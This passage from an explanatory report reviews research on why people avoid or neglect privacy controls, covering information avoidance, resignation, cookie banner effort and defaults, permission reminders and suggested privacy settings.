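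| Did not click to see the setting | – | 58% |

Someone who doesn't care about privacy will take the extra 50 cents in either group. They have no reason to click, because seeing the setting would not change their choice. In the group that could see it without clicking, 36% took the money.

Someone who would give up 50 cents to stay anonymous should always click to see whether the larger bonus comes with privacy. If it does, they can have both, and if it doesn't, they can take the smaller bonus. If they take the larger bonus without looking, they have a 50% chance of losing privacy that they value more than the extra money.

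If indifference were the only reason not to click, about 36% of people would therefore not have clicked, but 58% did not. The other 22% presumably cared enough to pay for privacy when they could see the choice, but preferred not to find out when they could avoid it. Some people did avoid the information, then, but they were only about a fifth of participants, and more of those who didn't look may simply not have cared. These estimates are rough because the groups were small, and the true gap in privacy choices could be anywhere between about 12 and 36 percentage points.

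Some people might have skipped the click out of laziness or confusion. To check this, Svirsky ran a version in which the button hid a second sum of money instead of a privacy setting, and 66% clicked, compared with 42% in the main experiment (p < 0.001). The effort of clicking therefore can't explain most of the refusals, though a third of people did not click even for money.

In an earlier round, Svirsky offered 111 people a series of bonuses to give up their anonymity. About 31% accepted 50 cents, while 42% refused even $5. The median participant in this experiment earned the equivalent of $13.56 an hour, so $5 was worth about 22 minutes of work. Svirsky calls $5 nearly an hour's wages, based on an estimate of average pay on Mechanical Turk.

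### What a scandal changed

Svirsky ran the first round 23 days before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, then repeated it twice with new participants. The repeats showed what people did when the risk of sharing Facebook data was in the news every day.

| Round in 2018 | Chose privacy when the setting was shown | Chose privacy when the setting was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February, before the scandal | 67% | 40% |
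| 29 March, at its height | 64% | 58% |
| 9 May, six weeks later | 63% | 46% |

The scandal made people more likely to click to reveal the setting when it was hidden, and therefore to choose privacy, but it made no significant difference to their choices when the setting was already visible. This fits discomfort better than a judgement about the stakes or a loss of trust, since either of those should have led more people to choose privacy when they could see the setting. Perhaps a risk is harder to ignore when everyone is talking about it.

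However, the evidence for this is fragile. The change in the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant when Svirsky excluded people who had failed a simple attention question. The participants in the three rounds may also have differed in other ways.

Svirsky's experiment does not directly test the behaviour in Grenoble either, because its participants avoided learning the consequence of a choice, while the person who found the list of visits "spooky" avoided the data itself. A record of where someone has been is also much more personal than a two-word privacy setting, so people might avoid it more often or be more curious about it.

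### Resignation and fatigue

The best-known figure on resignation comes from *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015), a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. It classified 58% as resigned, meaning that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. Overall, 84% agreed with the first statement and 65% with the second.

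The two answers were only weakly related, though. Even if they were completely unrelated, about 55% of people would have agreed with both statements, because so many agreed with each one. People who accept that they have little control may also just be realistic, and may not have stopped trying.

Turow and colleagues also asked people whether they would let their supermarket record their purchases in exchange for discounts, and 43% said yes. Of those, 57% were resigned, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Accepting such deals had almost no correlation with resignation (−0.01), but it correlated with believing that such trades are fair (0.56).

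The survey found that many people give up their data in deals they don't approve of in principle. The researchers argue that resignation explains this, since resigned people far outnumber the 21% who generally consider such trades fair. But resigned people were no more likely than anyone else to accept the deals, so the survey doesn't show that resignation is the cause.

Acceptance also fell when the interviewers told people what the supermarket would infer from their purchases. It dropped to 33% if the shop would infer whether they tended to buy low-fat food, 21% if it would infer their family's health, and 19% if it would infer their racial or ethnic background. Some people had apparently agreed because they thought little was at stake, and reconsidered when they heard what the data could reveal.

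People who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. Teaching people how companies collect data might make them feel more helpless unless they also learn an effective way to control it. Draper and Turow (2019) argue in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that companies' routine practices encourage it. Facebook's bin icon, which deleted nothing, would give users a good reason to feel resigned.

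The survey is more than 11 years old. In later interviews, including those in Grenoble and with users of the TikTok mock-up, some people still regarded data collection as unavoidable, but there were too few participants to show whether resignation has become more common.

A related idea is privacy fatigue, in which people grow tired of making privacy decisions and stop making them carefully. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, tested this with a browser extension that showed Americans the researchers' own cookie banners for a week. Where possible, the extension applied participants' choices to real websites. Half the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and the other half at most once an hour.

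Showing banners more often did not significantly change what people chose. This is evidence against fatigue building up over a few days, but participants had probably seen thousands of banners before the study, so both groups may already have been tired of them.

People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each banner while browsing normally. Farronato and colleagues estimate that banners would take up about $4 worth of each person's time a week if every site had one.

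### When declining is reasonable

Some economists and lawyers see no problem to solve. Cofone cites the legal scholar Richard Posner and the economist George Stigler for the view that people disclose information when it is in their interest. Stigler wrote that there is "no reason to interfere to protect one party" in voluntary transactions under normal competition. On this view, someone who ignores a dashboard has decided it isn't worth their time.

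The sums can be small. Lin (2021) estimated how much people value keeping demographic details private for its own sake, leaving aside any money they might lose by revealing them. The averages ranged from 14 cents to $2.37 per detail. At $36 an hour, the average American wage that Farronato and colleagues use, a person earns 14 cents in 14 seconds and $2.37 in about four minutes. Many people would need longer than that to find the right menu.

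However, Lin found that people differed widely in how much they cared about their data, and that it was often worth more to those who cared most than to companies. A control can therefore be worth a lot to a minority even if it wastes the average user's time.

*Breaking the Privacy Paradox* offers a different defence, that people can care about privacy and still go online without contradicting themselves if disclosing data doesn't in itself mean losing privacy. They may expect the company to treat the data properly. Declining to manage the data is then a form of trust, and that trust is reasonable only if the company deserves it.

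Others argue that letting recommender systems make tedious choices frees people for better things. Lara and del Valle (2026), who describe this argument in *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, reply that people who stop searching, comparing and deliberating may become worse at all three. Their reply concerns choices about what to watch or buy. It seems weaker for data controls, because deleting old searches is mostly a chore and gives people little practice in making decisions.

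Participants in Grenoble would have been right to think that little was at stake, because the app's history contained only what they had just told the team.

But people often think less carefully about privacy than this defence requires. Svirsky describes an experiment by Acquisti and colleagues that gave people either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their name, then let them swap it for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about 10% of those who started with the $12 card swapped. Both groups were choosing between the same two cards, so if people had a firm view of what anonymity is worth, the groups should have made similar choices.

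### Reminders of what apps collect

Participants who saw the TikTok mock-up suggested short prompts to get people to use data controls. Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, had tried something similar with 23 people on their own Android phones in 2014.

For the first week, the researchers only recorded which data the apps read. They then gave participants access to AppOps, a settings page hidden in Android at the time, where users could block each app from reading their location, contacts and other data. A week later, they added a daily reminder showing how many apps had read one type of data and how often. A button in the reminder opened the settings page.

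| | Settings page only (7 days) | Settings page and reminders (8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the page | 22 | 22 |
| Total visits to the page | 51 | 69 |
| People who blocked something | 15 | 16 |
| Permissions blocked | 272 | 122 |

The page alone led to most of the blocking, which suggests that many people had wanted such a control but lacked one. But interest faded quickly, and by the end of the week only one or two people a day were opening the page. The reminders brought people back, and of the last 122 permissions they blocked, 95 were blocked shortly after a reminder. Five people who had blocked nothing in the first week of access now did so.

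The study had no comparison group without reminders. But use had been falling, so it is unlikely that as many people would have returned without them.

These results support effort and lack of awareness as explanations more than discomfort. If discomfort usually made people look away, the large numbers in the reminders should have put them off. One participant found the count of 4,182 scary and said, "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone." This person blocked the weather app responsible and then removed it. Perhaps discomfort leads to avoidance mainly when people can't do anything useful about it, whereas here the remedy took only one tap.

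Three of the 23 never blocked anything. They had said they were comfortable with sharing their data or neutral about it, so they may have judged that little was at stake.

The reminders also had drawbacks. Participants ignored 41 of the 125 they received, and some arrived at bad moments. One covered a participant's running app during a run. People opened the settings after 23 of 41 first reminders about a type of data, but after only 11 of 41 second reminders. Three people also had to restore permissions because an app had stopped working properly.

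### Controls that are easier to find

In August 2022, *Less is Not More* (Im, Wang and colleagues, 2023) asked 110 American Facebook users to find three advertising settings in their own accounts. The study randomly assigned 22 people to each of five designs, Facebook's normal one and four with extra links.

In the hardest task, participants had to find out which advertisers had used customer lists to reach them. Five of the 22 people with Facebook's own design found the right page, compared with 14 of the 22 who had a panel of direct links at the top of their feed. People found the direct links as easy to use as links to general settings pages, so the extra options did not seem to overwhelm them.

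Participants preferred links inside the ads to a panel above their feed, even though the panel was the most effective design. In early tests, people overlooked the new buttons until the researchers made them blue, so a control may have to be slightly intrusive for people to notice it. Some participants reached the right page without understanding what the setting did.

This is good evidence that effort stops people who want to change a setting. It doesn't show how many people want to, because the researchers paid participants to look. Even someone who considers all such settings pointless would have searched for them.

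Farronato and colleagues tested the effect of effort more directly, using cookie banners that left people free to choose. With a neutral banner, 61% accepted all cookies during normal browsing. When rejecting them took extra clicks, rejections fell by 9.4% during normal browsing and by 17.8% on sites the researchers had told people to visit. Changing the order or colour of the buttons mattered much less. A few seconds of effort therefore changes some decisions, but most people accepted cookies even when refusing was just as easy.

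### Defaults and automatic deletion

A default determines what happens to people who make no choice. Closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response during normal browsing, after accepting everything. More than half of participants (52.2%) thought closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance.

Rejection by default would give these people what they expect. Yet Farronato and colleagues estimate that users overall would be slightly better off with acceptance by default, as long as the banner shows all the options clearly, because most people accept when they choose. The researchers allow for mistaken beliefs about closing the banner, but otherwise treat people's choices as a guide to what is good for them. If some people accept because they would rather not think about the consequences, the researchers probably underestimate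 the value of a protective default.

In the model, a single browser setting applied to every site did much better than either default. It was worth about $3.70 more per person per week than the best banner, mainly because it saved time, and 62.4% of participants said they would prefer it. With neutral banners, about 69% made the same choice on every site, so they could choose once and get the same result with far fewer decisions, which again suggests that effort matters.

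Automatic deletion should help for the same reason, but the evidence is weaker. Most smart speaker owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey said they would probably turn it on, but this was only a stated intention.

A better test would turn on automatic deletion for a random half of new accounts and count how many people switch it off. It should also record what deleted history people miss, since a three-month limit could erase the kind that some people in Grenoble wanted as a memory aid.

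### Suggested settings

An app can suggest a setting instead of choosing one for users. In *The Persuasive Effect of Privacy Recommendations* (Knijnenburg and Jin, 2013), participants imagined using HotSpots, an app that recommended places and could share the user's location on Facebook. They had eight options, from using every feature to turning the app off.

In the first study, 100 people chose an option for each of ten activities and said what they thought of the activity, for instance that it was exciting, private or embarrassing. Their opinions predicted their choices fairly well. Guessing the most popular option for each opinion would have been right 43% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random.

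In the second study, with 368 people, most versions of the app asked for this opinion and then suggested one or more options. The table compares how often people chose an option when it was suggested with how often people who saw no suggestions chose it.

| What the app suggested | Chose a suggested option | Chose the same options without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A short list, with other options behind a link | 92% | 67% |
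| One option, with the others behind a link | 75% | 36% |
| One option, highlighted among all eight | 63% | 36% |

People followed the suggestions most often when other options took an extra click, which again supports effort as the explanation. But highlighting one option also had a large effect, even though the others were just as easy to choose. Many people seem to have had no firm preference, which makes it unlikely that they had carefully weighed the stakes.

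The short list made the decision feel easier than the full list did, by about half a standard deviation, but only when both versions first asked people for their opinion of the activity. People who saw all eight options without being asked that question were more satisfied and felt less threatened than those who answered it and then saw the same list. The question may have been tiresome or reminded people of the risks of sharing. Knijnenburg and Jin suggest that an app could infer the answer from earlier choices or a status update, though it would then need to analyse more personal data to give privacy advice.

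The suggestions in this study reflected what earlier participants had chosen. A company could use the same design to suggest the options that give it the most data, and many users would probably follow those suggestions too.
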